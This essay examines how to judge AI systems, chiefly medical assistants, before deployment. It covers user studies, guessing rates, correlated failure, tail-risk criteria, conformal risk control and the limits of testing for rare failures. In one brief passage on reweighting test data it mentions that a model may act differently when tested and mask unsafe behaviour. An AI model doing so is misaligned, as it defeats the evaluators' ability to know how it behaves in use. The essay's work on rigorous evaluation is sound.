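An exam question gives all the relevant facts, but a worried person typing at home may leave out the most important one. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Doctors wrote ten scenarios in which someone has to decide whether to stay at home, call an ambulance or do something in between. The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in Britain and gave most of them a chatbot built on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The rest, a control group, could use whatever they normally would at home, such as a search engine.

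When the researchers gave the models the whole scenario, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time on average. In conversations with participants, they mentioned one only 66% to 73% of the time. Participants' final answers included a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group, which had no chatbot, did better, with 1.76 times the odds of naming one. The two groups did about equally well at choosing what to do, and both were wrong more often than right.

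Relevant information went missing at two points. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read, the participant's first message left out something important. The models also tended to mention about two conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were relevant. Participants relayed slightly more than one, of which 39% were relevant, so they were barely better than chance at picking out the relevant ones.

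Wording also mattered. Two people sent very similar messages describing the symptoms of a bleed around the brain. One was correctly advised to seek emergency care, and the other was advised to lie down in a dark room. Neither could have known that a similar message had produced the opposite advice.

According to Nature Asia (2026), Bean and colleagues concluded that current models were not ready for direct patient care. The models in the study are now old, and newer ones may ask better questions. The participants were also acting out scenarios, and people who are really ill might describe their symptoms more fully. But the study's lesson about simulated users doesn't depend on the age of the models. When the researchers replaced the participants with language models playing patients, the results were better and less varied than with real people, and only weakly correlated with the real people's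 results. An authority that accepts a pass rate on simulated users, as the gate for enterprise agents might, could greatly overestimate how well a system works with real ones.

### How often models guess

A model that doesn't know an answer can say so or give a wrong one. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures this with factual questions about subjects such as law, health and software. Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines a model's hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among all its responses that weren't correct, which also include partly correct answers and refusals to answer. Guessing rate is a plainer name for this.

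Guessing rates vary widely among the leading models. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A few weeks later, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put the newer GPT-6.2 Astra at 59%.

Artificial Analysis also gives each model a net score, the percentage of questions it gets right minus the percentage it gets wrong. The published figures are enough to estimate the shares of questions each model got right and wrong.

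| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 50% | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 17% | 48 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 67 |

Argon and Opus have nearly the same score but fail in very different ways. Opus answers many more questions correctly, but it also gives about eight times as many wrong answers. A researcher who checks every fact would probably prefer Opus, while Argon would be safer for an unattended service that tells people their legal deadlines. Fable has the best score of any model and answers far more questions correctly than Argon, but it still gives about six times as many wrong answers.

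The percentages show that a model's accuracy is a poor guide to what it does when it doesn't know the answer. They don't measure how often people get wrong answers in everyday use, because Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, and a system in real use can often look facts up.

The rate of guessing also changes between versions, and sometimes it rises. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports that the rate fell by 38 percentage points from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro. From GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, it rose by 9 points, while the model's score on the overall Artificial Analysis index rose by 5. The cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol gained 2 points on the same index but lost 14 on one test of coding questions because it left out key facts more often.

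Even a single version of a model can behave differently depending on its settings. Gemini 4 Carbon had a guessing rate of 11% at its high reasoning setting, but Artificial Analysis lists a rate of 4% for the medium setting. An authorization that named the model but not the setting would cover both settings.

### One model instead of many doctors

Suppose that 5% of doctors always miss a certain condition and that 1,000 patients with it each see a different doctor. On average, 50 patients will go undiagnosed, and the number will nearly always be between 35 and 65. Now suppose that all 1,000 use one AI model instead, and that there is a 5% chance that this model always misses the condition. The expected number is still 50, but the actual number will be either zero or 1,000.

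The standard deviation measures this difference. If *n* doctors or models each see *m* patients, the standard deviation of the number of misses is *m*√(*n* × 0.05 × 0.95).

| Who sees the 1,000 patients | Expected misses | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 doctors with 1 patient each | 50 | 7 |
| 20 doctors with 50 patients each | 50 | 49 |
| 1 AI model | 50 | 218 |

Correlated failure occurs when many copies of a system fail on the same inputs because they share a weakness. As the middle row shows, doctors have a milder form of it, since one doctor's weakness can affect all of that doctor's patients. Doctors also learn from the same textbooks, so a mistake in a textbook can mislead a whole generation of them.

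The calculation assumes that the model either always misses the condition or never does. If it missed 5% of these patients at random, a different 5% on every run, the standard deviation would be 7, the same as for 1,000 doctors. Inconsistency, which Rabanser and colleagues count against an agent, would then protect the public from a mass failure. As with System B, consistent failure is worse than inconsistent failure only when nobody knows about it.

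Correlated failure also makes second opinions less useful. If each of the 1,000 patients sees a second doctor, chosen at random, the expected number of missed cases falls from 50 to 2.5. Asking the same model again doesn't help if it always misses the condition. Asking another company's model should help more, but the two may share weaknesses. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* found that models from different families gave identical wrong answers to the hardest questions. Five models choosing at random among four wrong options would all pick the same one only once in 256 times.

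The genetics study suggests that the models learned the same false associations or trained on overlapping texts, but says its evidence can't identify the cause. Some identical errors could instead mean that the answer key is wrong, as it was for some τ-bench tasks. The shared errors involved questions about probabilities and about areas of science that are still changing, where an answer key can go out of date.

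AI has two advantages over doctors here. First, a tester can run a model thousands of times without harming anyone. If a model always misses a condition, one test case with that condition will expose it, as long as someone thinks to include one. Finding the 5% of doctors with the same weakness would mean testing every doctor. For AI, the 5% in the example is uncertainty about one model, and a good test can remove much of it before the model is used on patients.

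The second advantage is that fixing a model once can fix every copy, whereas retraining one doctor helps only that doctor's patients. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of always missing the condition and that, if it does, its developer notices and fixes the problem after 20 missed patients. The expected number of misses is then one instead of 50, far fewer than with the doctors. A weakness that affects every patient is also easier to spot than one confined to a few doctors.

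How much this helps depends on how quickly the harm becomes visible. A missed case of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, usually becomes obvious within days. A missed early cancer may take years to show, and by then the model could have been used on millions of people. The repair needs testing too, because an update can improve a model overall but make it worse at something else, as happened with GPT-6.2 Sol.

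### What an exam pass implies about everything else

A medical licensing exam tests only a small part of a doctor's job, and the licensing board assumes she can do the rest. The board doesn't check whether she would notice that a lab report belongs to another patient, or that a patient is too frightened to mention a symptom. Exam writers can leave out such skills because nearly everyone who knows enough medicine to pass also has them. She has usually also spent years on wards, where supervisors would have noticed if she lacked them.

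In an AI model, skills don't group together the way they do in people. Of the three models Bean tested, Llama 3 was the best at naming relevant conditions from a full scenario (99%) and the worst at choosing what to do (49%). The researchers also checked whether exam scores predict how well a model helps real users. They compared each model's score on 236 MedQA questions about the conditions in their scenarios with its users' results, and the two were largely uncorrelated. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions for a scenario while its users scored below 20%.

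A high score might also mean less for a model than for a person. Old exam questions are widely available online, so a model may have trained on some of them, like a candidate who has seen the exam in advance. Bedi's altered questions were meant to avoid this problem.

The evidence that medical exams work comes from studies of people and may not apply to AI systems. Like an exam's reliability, the link between scores and results depends on who takes the exam, so it holds only for populations similar to the one studied. Norcini and Gray measured the link between exam scores and patients' deaths among doctors who had all been through medical school and residency. No similar study of AI models seems to exist, and one would be hard to do because there are only a few dozen leading models and they change every few months.

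Exams don't predict much about people either, as the weak link between USMLE scores and patients' deaths showed, and a board would never license someone who had only passed the exam. A passing score therefore supports a weaker conclusion about a model than about a doctor, mainly because the model hasn't had the supervised training that licensed doctors normally have. But testers can make up for some of this by testing the model's other skills directly, which they could never do for every doctor.

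### Are the hidden differences at least as serious?

The third premise was that AI systems have hidden differences at least as serious as those among professionals. Evidence that weak spots fade as average performance rises, or that users notice them in time, would have counted against it.

Some weaknesses have shrunk. Newer models break fewer rules and are better calibrated, and the language gap one might expect in medical exams has mostly disappeared. But outcome consistency has hardly improved in two years, and GPT-6.2 Astra guesses more than its predecessor. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* warns that the ranking of agents can change with the sample of tasks, the mix of difficulty and the judge, so a weakness on one benchmark may not appear on another.

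There is less sign that users notice. Bean's participants could hardly tell good suggestions from bad ones, and on GAIA the agents' confidence didn't reliably indicate which tasks they had failed. Rabanser and colleagues also describe a customer who asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for a family funeral. It wrongly told him that he could claim the refund after travelling, and its answer gave no sign of doubt. He bought a full-price ticket, the airline refused to refund him, and a Canadian tribunal ordered it to pay damages. Professionals who use one system every day for the same task may learn how it tends to behave, but someone who asks a medical question once a year can't.

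The differences among AI systems are real, often large and mostly hidden from ordinary users. It is harder to say whether they are as serious as the differences among doctors, because the studies of doctors measure deaths, while most studies of AI measure wrong answers. The strongest reason to think they could be more serious is correlated failure, but that argument is based mainly on arithmetic and on how models work, not on a record of mass harm. The premise is most convincing for a general-purpose model that advises the public without supervision, and much weaker for a narrow system whose developer has tested every common case type and whose output a physician checks.

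## Criteria that judge the worst results

An authority that judges an AI system by its worst results has to decide which results are the worst, and that choice can change whether it approves the system. Systems A and B from the earlier example both fail in 5% of cases. A fails equally often in all ten case types, while B fails only in type 10, where it fails in half the cases. The gate in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* would approve both, since it approves any agent that passes at least 95% of its tests. The table compares them under other criteria.

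| Criterion | System A | System B | Better system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean failure rate | 5% | 5% | Neither |
| Failure rate that 90% of case types stay within | 5% | 0% | B |
| Failure rate that 95% of case types stay within | 5% | 50% | A |
| Tail average, worst fifth of case types | 5% | 25% | A |
| Worst-group rate | 5% | 50% | A |
| pass^5 | 77% | 90% | B |
| Weighted failures per 1,000 cases, if type 10 counts tenfold | 95 | 500 | A |

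### Percentiles and tail averages

A percentile limit is a standard that all but a small share of case types must meet, as with characteristic strength for concrete. Let *X* be the failure rate of a case type picked at random, and let *s* be the share of case types that may do worse. The limit applies to the smallest *x* for which P(*X* ≤ *x*) ≥ 1 − *s*. For B, this value is 0% when *s* is 10%, because nine types out of ten have no failures, but 50% when *s* is 5%. A regulator who chose 10% would therefore see a value of 0% for B even if B failed every type-10 case.

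Investors call this number value at risk. Another defect, which Rockafellar and Uryasev point out in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk* (2000), is that two investments together can have a higher value at risk than the sum of their separate values at risk. The same can happen with AI agents. Suppose two agents each fail in 8% of cases and each failure is a loss of 1. With *s* at 10%, each agent's value at risk is zero. If a company uses both agents on every case and they fail independently, at least one fails in about 15% of cases, so the pair's value at risk is 1.

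Rockafellar and Uryasev prefer the tail average, the mean result in the worst share *s*. Their formula for it is the minimum, over all values of *t*, of

*t* + (average of max(*X* − *t*, 0)) / *s*

For B with *s* at 20%, setting *t* to 0 gives an average excess of 5 points, because one type in ten exceeds 0 by 50 points. Dividing by 0.2 gives 25%. Setting *t* to 10% gives 10 + 4/0.2, or 30%, and no value of *t* gives less than 25%. With ten case types, it is easier to average the failure rates of the worst two, 50% and 0%, which also gives 25%. The formula is useful because Rockafellar and Uryasev could minimise it directly for large problems, without finding the percentile first. Their *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (2002) extends the definition to the discrete values that a finite set of tests produces.

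The tail average can never be lower than the mean, so a limit on the tail average is also a limit on the mean. *Robustness Starts with the Objective* (2026) uses this fact to check whether a new program is better than an old one. Language models write the programs, which do jobs such as packing virtual machines onto servers. If the new program has lower average losses even in the 5% of inputs where it compares worst with the old one, it must also have lower average losses across all inputs. In three case studies, choosing programs by the tail average instead of the 95th percentile gave 46% to 62% more improvement over the old programs in the worst 5% of inputs.

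Anyone who publishes a tail average has to say what it averages. The 5% for A and 25% for B are averages over case types. Over single runs, the worst fifth consists of all the failures (5% of runs) and some successes (15% of runs), so the tail average is 25% for both systems. *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (2026) describes the general pattern: when imperfect results make up a smaller share of all results than the tail does, the tail average moves exactly with the mean. A tail average over single passes and fails would therefore often give a regulator no information beyond the mean.

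### The worst group and who defines it

The worst-group rate is the largest value of P(failure | case type) among the case types. It has a practical advantage over the mean because it doesn't depend on how common each case type is. In a clinic where type 10 makes up 30% of requests, B's mean failure rate rises from 5% to 15%. A clinic's mean is a weighted average of its case types' failure rates, so it can't exceed the worst of them. If an authority limits the worst-group rate to 10%, the mean will stay at or below 10% for any mix of those case types, provided the cases within each type stay the same.

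One objection is that the worst-group rate depends on who draws the group boundaries. If B's developer merges the ten case types into two groups of five, the rate drops from 50% to 10%. If B always fails with half of the type-10 medicines and never with the other half, a critic can raise the rate to 100% by splitting that type in two. With enough splitting, each failed case has its own group, and every imperfect system has a worst-group rate of 100%.

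Smaller groups also make the worst result depend more on chance. Suppose testers run 2,000 cases on System A, whose true failure rate is 5% everywhere. With ten groups of 200, the worst group will typically show a failure rate of about 7%. With 100 groups of 20, there is about an 80% chance that at least one group shows 20% or more. An authority therefore needs to fix the case types and a minimum number of cases for each before testing begins, and to allow for chance when interpreting the results. Clinicians can judge better than developers which distinctions matter to patients, and they have less reason to merge a weak group with a strong one, but they can't list weaknesses that nobody has thought of.

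The tail average gives some protection against groups that nobody has named. *Quantile Risk Control* (Jake Snell, Zollo and colleagues, 2022) describes it as the worst mean loss in any subgroup of a given size. For single runs of either system, no group that makes up at least a tenth of cases can have a failure rate above 50%, however the group is defined. B's type 10 reaches that limit. A could reach it only in a group that contained all of its failures, and nobody could define such a group in advance because A's failures are random.

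### Succeeding every time

Customers often need a system to get the same task right every time. *τ-bench* (2024), the source of the customer-service tasks that Rabanser and colleagues later used, introduced pass^k to measure this. If runs are independent and *p* is a system's chance of success at a task, pass^k is the average of *p*^*k* over all tasks. A has a pass^5 of 0.95⁵, or 77%, and B has 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5⁵, or 90%.

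Testers don't know *p*, so they estimate pass^k by running each task *n* times, counting the successes *c*, and dividing the number of ways to choose *k* runs from the *c* successes by the number of ways to choose *k* from all *n*. If an agent succeeds in six of eight runs, six of the 56 ways to choose five runs contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^5 is 6/56, or 11%. The similarly named pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* runs succeeds, and is close to 100% for both systems when *k* is 5. It suits programming, where a computer can try several solutions and keep one that works, but not airline refunds, which are issued only once.

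*Beyond pass@1* (2026) cites an early τ-bench result in which GPT-4o, a model from 2024, succeeded in 61% of single attempts at retail tasks but in all eight attempts only 25% of the time. This shows that the model was unreliable, but also that its failures were concentrated in certain tasks. If every task had had the same 61% chance of success, the model would have succeeded in all eight attempts only about 2% of the time, so it must have been able to do some of the tasks almost every time.

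Pass^k doesn't show which tasks have changed between versions. After an update, a system could start solving ten tasks in every run and stop doing so for ten others, and the share of tasks solved every time would stay the same. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) therefore labels each task as consistently solved or not and compares the labels before and after a change with McNemar's test, which considers only the tasks that switched. With ten gains and ten losses, the test would show no significant difference, so a customer who relies on the lost tasks would need to see a list of the tasks that switched.

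### Failures in one place and failures anywhere

For a given mean success rate, pass^k is lowest when every task has the same chance of success. A can fail on any task, so many of its sets of five runs include a failure. B fails on only a tenth of the tasks, so fewer of its sets do, and pass^k favours B. Spreading failures evenly also gives the lowest worst-group failure rate and tail average, but lower is better for those two measures, so they favour A.

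Which criterion is more useful depends on what the authority can do about type 10. If B's scope excludes type 10, its pass^5 is 100%, against 77% for A. Even if a filter catches only nine out of ten type-10 requests, those that slip through are 1% of the original requests and half of them fail, so B's failure rate is about 0.5%, a tenth of A's. An authority could therefore use worst-group rates to find the weak case types, narrow the scope to exclude them, and then apply pass^k to what remains.

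Sometimes nobody can recognise the weak cases in advance, for instance when failure depends on an illness missing from the patient's record. Replacing B with A would then cut the risk for type-10 patients from 50% to 5%, but raise it from zero to 5% for everyone else. The average patient would be no better off. An authority that chose A would be deciding that a small risk for everyone is fairer than a large one for a few.

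Developers may be able to make failures easier to anticipate. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) describes fine-tuning models so that testers can forecast their worst failures in use from a much smaller set of test results. In one experiment, a password game, this training reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60, compared with less than 6 for training that only reduced risk. The forecasts cover the severity of the worst failures, so they would help an authority set a limit but wouldn't help a user identify which requests to avoid.

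### Weighting failures by severity

Under the criteria so far, a wrong dose of a blood thinner and a misspelled name each count as one failure. In *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026) propose running a model many times on the same request, estimating the probability *p*ᵢ of each kind of answer, and assigning each kind a loss *C*ᵢ. The expected loss is the sum of the products *p*ᵢ*C*ᵢ, and an authority could set a limit on it.

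In 1,000 cases, A has five failures in each case type and B has 50 in type 10. If a type-10 failure has a weight of 10 and any other failure has a weight of 1, A's loss is 45 + 50, or 95, and B's is 500. If a type-10 failure has a weight of only 0.1, A's loss is 45.5 and B's is 5. The losses are equal only when all failures have the same weight. Whoever sets the weight of a type-10 failure therefore decides which system is rated better. A company might give an unnecessary refusal almost no weight because the patient can see a doctor instead, but a patient who goes a week without medicine would give it more.

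Even with weights that everyone accepts, an expected loss is an average and can still hide the tail. Suppose one system makes mistakes with a loss of 1 in 10% of cases, and another makes mistakes with a loss of 1,000 in 0.01% of cases. Both have an expected loss of 0.1, and both average a loss of 1 over their worst 10% of cases. Over the worst 1%, the first system's average is still 1, but the second's rises to 10 because its large losses are averaged over fewer cases. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues that when losses have a long tail, the mean doesn't summarize what matters. It notes that nuclear regulators require several layers of protection and don't judge safety by expected outcomes.

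Weighting failures by how often each situation occurs can hide a tail in the same way. Levy and Perl multiply the failure probability in each condition by how often the condition occurs, add up the results, and compare the total with the acceptable risk. The total is 5% for both A and B. In their example of an automatic braking system, scratches on the camera lens often cause failures but are uncommon, so they get a low weight. Levy and Perl also suggest giving each condition its own risk budget. The authority would then reject B if it allowed 5% in each case type, but not if it allowed 50% for type 10 and zero for the others, which adds up to the same total.

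A separate limit on severe failures avoids much of this difficulty. The authority sets one limit for failures in general and a much lower one for a short list of severe events, as Utah does by requiring that the AI miss no hard stops. People then have to agree on which failures are severe, but not on how many wrong refusals are as bad as one death.

### Guarantees from a finite test

A test covers only some of the cases a system will meet, so the measured tail may look better than the true one. Statisticians have developed methods that allow for this without assuming a bell curve or any other shape for the distribution. The formulas used for concrete are unsafe for AI because they assume such a shape.

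Quantile risk control, the method of Snell and colleagues, works in four steps:

1. The tester runs the system on *n* cases and sorts the losses from best to worst.
2. For each loss in the list, the tester calculates a minimum share of future losses that will be no worse. The calculation makes all these minimums hold together with a chosen probability, such as 95%.
3. The tester treats any share of future cases that the minimums leave uncovered as if it had the worst possible loss.
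4. The tester calculates a percentile, tail average or mean from this pessimistic distribution, and the result is an upper bound on the true value.

The second step works because the position of a loss in a sorted random sample follows known rules, whatever the system is. With 100 test cases, for example, a tester can be 95% confident that at least 97% of future losses will be no worse than the worst one in the test. Suppose that worst loss was 0.2 on a scale where 1 is the maximum. From this alone, the tester has to allow for a loss of 1 in 3% of future cases and a loss of 0.2 in the rest of the worst tenth. The upper bound on the tail average is then 0.44, more than twice the worst loss in the test.

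Real bounds are similarly cautious. In an image-recognition experiment, Snell and colleagues could guarantee a tail average of at most 0.419, while the actual figure was 0.207. The best bound on the mean was much closer, at 0.055 against an actual 0.048. *Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control* (2026) also notes that the method often overestimates risk, and cites later work with tighter bounds. A strict limit on the guaranteed tail would thus reject some systems whose true tail is acceptable. Choosing a system for its tail can also weaken the guarantee on the mean. When Snell and colleagues chose the setting with the best bound on the tail average instead of the best bound on the mean, the tail bound improved only from 0.472 to 0.453, and the mean bound worsened from 0.088 to 0.107.

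Conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues describe in *Conformal Risk Control* (2022), adjusts the system until it meets a limit. It needs a setting *λ* that makes the system more cautious, such as the confidence below which an AI must pass a request to a physician. Let *R*(*λ*) be the average loss on *n* test cases, *M* the largest possible loss and *α* the limit. The tester chooses the smallest *λ* for which

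(*n* × *R*(*λ*) + *M*) / (*n* + 1) ≤ *α*

The average loss has to stay within the limit even if the next case turns out as badly as possible. Angelopoulos and colleagues applied this rule to software that marks polyps in images of the gut, with a limit of 10% on the average share of a polyp that it missed. With 1,000 test cases, the software could miss at most 9.91% on average in the test. Over 1,000 random divisions of the data, it then missed 9.87% on average, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points.

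Those figures imply that the software exceeded 10% in nearly half of the divisions. The guarantee allows this because it is an average over both the test data and the next case, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains. An authority that approves one system on one set of test data would probably want the kind of guarantee that Snell and colleagues offer, which holds with 95% probability for that system.

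Conformal risk control can also limit the chance of a result worse than some standard, if the loss is set to 1 for such results and 0 for all others. To protect every case type, the tester can find the right setting for each one and use the most cautious. Angelopoulos and colleagues left open whether the tail average can have such a guarantee.

The method requires that more caution never increases the loss. An AI that refuses more prescriptions makes fewer wrong renewals but leaves more patients without medicine, so a loss that counts both could rise. In the worst case, the expected loss could then come close to its maximum despite a limit of 10%. The simplest fix is to replace the loss at each setting with the worst loss at that setting or any more cautious one. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) notes that doing this for every case inflates the losses, while doing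 it only for the average gives a guarantee that holds exactly only as the number of test cases grows without limit. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows that the guarantee depends on stability, meaning that the chosen setting barely changes when the tester removes one test case.

*Prompt Risk Control* (2023) applies such bounds to prompts, the instructions that developers give a language model. The developer writes several candidate prompts, discards any whose bound on the tail or another chosen measure exceeds a limit, and picks the best of those that remain.

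All these guarantees assume that test cases and future cases are, in effect, drawn at random from the same pool. If only the mix of case types changes, and the tester knows the new mix, reweighting the test cases can restore the guarantee. For a clinic where 30% of requests are type 10, instead of 10%, each type-10 test case counts three times and each of the others about 0.78 times. Reweighting cannot account for requests that were missing from the test. A model may also behave differently when it is being tested, and *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* warns that an apparent pass could itself be a sign that a model is masking unsafe behaviour. No statistical method can correct for that, because the test results would not reflect how the model behaves in use.

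### Proposals for deployment decisions

Levy and Perl complain that no major framework puts a figure on acceptable risk or gives a technical way to check compliance. Their complaint covers the EU's AI Act, the voluntary framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, China's rules and the Council of Europe's AI convention. Utah's agreements do contain figures, but each agreement covers one product. US bank supervisors haven't filled the gap either. Their 2026 guidance on managing the risks of models excludes generative AI because it is new and changing quickly, according to Garcia-Lorite and Merino.

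Levy and Perl propose that an authority set the acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs. A tester then makes many small random changes to an input and, for each one, records the model's confidence in its most likely wrong answer. If these scores follow a bell curve, or do so after a mathematical transformation, the tester can calculate how often a change would produce an error. The tester repeats this for many inputs, averages the results and adds a margin for sampling error. The system passes if the total does not exceed the acceptable probability.

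Separating the value judgement from the measurement is a good idea whichever criterion the authority uses, because it stops a developer from choosing the limit after seeing the results. The test has serious gaps. It starts only from inputs that the model already gets right, so if B always failed on the same half of type-10 cases, the test would leave those cases out. Averaging can also hide a weak group. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the scores often don't follow a bell curve when someone adds typing errors to a language model's input, and that random changes can miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness. Their braking example is a proof of concept. By their own formula for the margin, testing its limit of one failure in a billion would take about two billion billion samples.

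Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, judge the AI together with the people who check it. Their method, from the data company Scale AI, sets a minimum success rate for the combination and finds the cheapest rule for choosing which cases a person reviews. The deploying organisation can also limit the tail average or the chance of a severe event, with the loss and the tolerance fixed beforehand. In a test on 750 audits of patient records, GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. Under a rule that sent cases to a person when the model reported low confidence, reaching a 76% success rate required human review of 39.2% of cases for GPT-5.4 and 29.6% for Sonnet 5.

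The same approach would distinguish A from B. Suppose physicians correctly decide 95% of the cases they review, and B reports low confidence on every type-10 request. Physicians then review 10% of requests, and the combined success rate is 90% + 0.1 × 95%, or 99.5%. If A's confidence doesn't indicate which requests it gets wrong, the combined rate stays at 95% however many requests the physicians review. The result depends heavily on the reviewers' accuracy. Where nobody has measured that accuracy, Chatrath and colleagues let the organisation assume a figure as long as it states the assumption.

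Some gates also allow a result between pass and fail. *AgentAssay* (2026) blocks an agent that clearly fails, and refers it to a person if the results are inconclusive or the tests cover too little of what the agent does. Chatrath and colleagues choose the review rule on one set of cases and test it on another. The lower end of the confidence range for the success rate has to reach the target, so a good average in a small sample isn't enough. If it falls short, the verdict can be "insufficient evidence", and the organisation must collect fresh cases before it tests a revised rule.

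## How much testing can show about rare failures

The rarer the failure an authority wants to rule out, the more evidence it needs. At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, a service that handles 10 million requests a year would fail about 1,000 times a year. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) makes this calculation for language models and points out that two models with similar benchmark scores can differ by an order of magnitude in their expected number of failures.

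### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails in a share *p* of cases and testers run *n* independent cases. The chance that they see no failures is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%, because at any higher rate a clean test would be even less likely. Taking logarithms of (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so the bound is

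*p* ≈ 3/*n*

This is the rule of three. Kaur (2026) applies it to AI safety tests in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* and gives the exact numbers in the middle column below. The last column multiplies them by 50, for an authority that wants the same assurance about each of 50 case types.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean tests needed | Clean tests for 50 case types |
|---|---|---|
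| 1 in 100 | 299 | 14,950 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 149,750 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 1,497,800 |

Testers have to choose the cases for each type deliberately. If a type makes up 1% of requests, 30,000 randomly chosen tests include only about 300 of that type. That is enough to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 100 for that type, but not 1 in 10,000.

Requiring a perfect record can also reject good systems. A system with a failure rate of 1 in a million fails 100 times less often than a limit of 1 in 10,000 allows. Over 1.5 million tests, it will fail 1.5 times on average and has a 22% chance of no failures. Testers can allow for a failure, but then they need more tests. One failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 47,000 tests per case type.

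Kaur compares these numbers with existing safety benchmarks. If a model complies with none of the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, an assessor can be 95% confident that it complies with fewer than 1 in 174 such requests. That is useful if the concern is a failure rate of 1 in 100. But a model that complied with 1 in 1,000 would also pass all 520 tests 59% of the time. Suppose an assessor thinks a model's true rate is equally likely to be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 2,000. After 520 passes, the probability of the higher rate falls only from 50% to about 44%.

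### Aircraft and cars

By the rule of three, showing that a system meets aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours would take about three billion hours of testing without a failure, which is impractical. The limit is still reasonable. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) notes that it implies about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

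In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculated how long testers would have to run software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight before they saw it fail. With one copy, the wait would average 1.1 million years. With 10,000 copies running at once, it would still average 114 years.

Engineers sometimes hope to do better by fixing each bug they find and extrapolating the improvement. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the required reliability after 23 fixes, but finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years.

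Butler and Finelli found an exception: if software acts only once a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, testers can show the same reliability in about 16 months. Many AI systems are closer to this exception than to flight controls. A prescription service, for example, acts once per request, and testers can run thousands of copies at the same time. However, Butler and Finelli add that someone must also determine whether each answer is right, which often takes much longer than running the program. If a run costs 10 cents and software can mark it, 1.5 million tests cost $150,000. If a physician has to mark each one for $5, that adds $7.5 million.

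Littlewood and Strigini considered a program that has run for *t* hours without failing. For someone who knows nothing else about the program, the chance that it will run for another *s* hours without failing is *t*/(*t* + *s*). After 1,000 hours without a failure, there is an even chance of another 1,000. To have an even chance of a billion failure-free hours, the program would first have to run for a billion hours in testing without failing.

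A development method's good record doesn't provide enough assurance either. If a method has produced ten sufficiently reliable programs out of ten, and nothing else is known about it, the same reasoning gives the next program an 11 in 12 chance of being reliable enough. That is encouraging, but a 1 in 12 chance of falling short is too high for software that an aircraft depends on.

Kalra and Paddock (2016) did this calculation for self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*. In 2013, American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. Showing that they were 20% safer than human drivers would take the same fleet 11 billion miles, or about 500 years. Reported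 injuries are much more common, at 77 per 100 million miles, so the fleet could rule out a higher injury rate in two months if it caused none.

### Adding what people knew before the test

A carmaker usually has other evidence before road tests begin, such as checks on a simple backup system that brings the car to a safe stop. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) combines such evidence with the test results. In its example, an assessor starts out 90% confident (odds of 9 to 1) that a car is at least 100 times safer than human drivers. The assessor needs to be 95% confident (odds of 19 to 1) that the car is at least as safe as human drivers.

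The assessor has no evidence about the remaining 10%, so the method assigns it to the case that is hardest to rule out, a car only just worse than a human driver. That car would drive 69 million miles without a death about 47% of the time, while the very safe car would do so more than 99% of the time. A clean record over this distance therefore multiplies the odds that the car is very safe by about 2.1, to 19 to 1. The assessor needs 69 million miles instead of 275 million.

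The reduction comes entirely from the assessor's earlier confidence. An assessor who starts out only 10% confident needs 476 million miles. A single death raises the distance for the confident assessor from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion, according to the formula of Zhao and colleagues, because it is hard to reconcile with the belief that the car is extremely safe.

Software updates cause a similar problem. Suppose the old version has completed its 69 million miles and the assessor is 99% sure that the new version is no worse. The new version then needs another 19 million miles. If the assessor is only 80% sure, the new version needs 170 million, more than the old one did. For AI systems, this problem mostly affects evidence from real use, because developers can rerun a set of test questions on a new version overnight.

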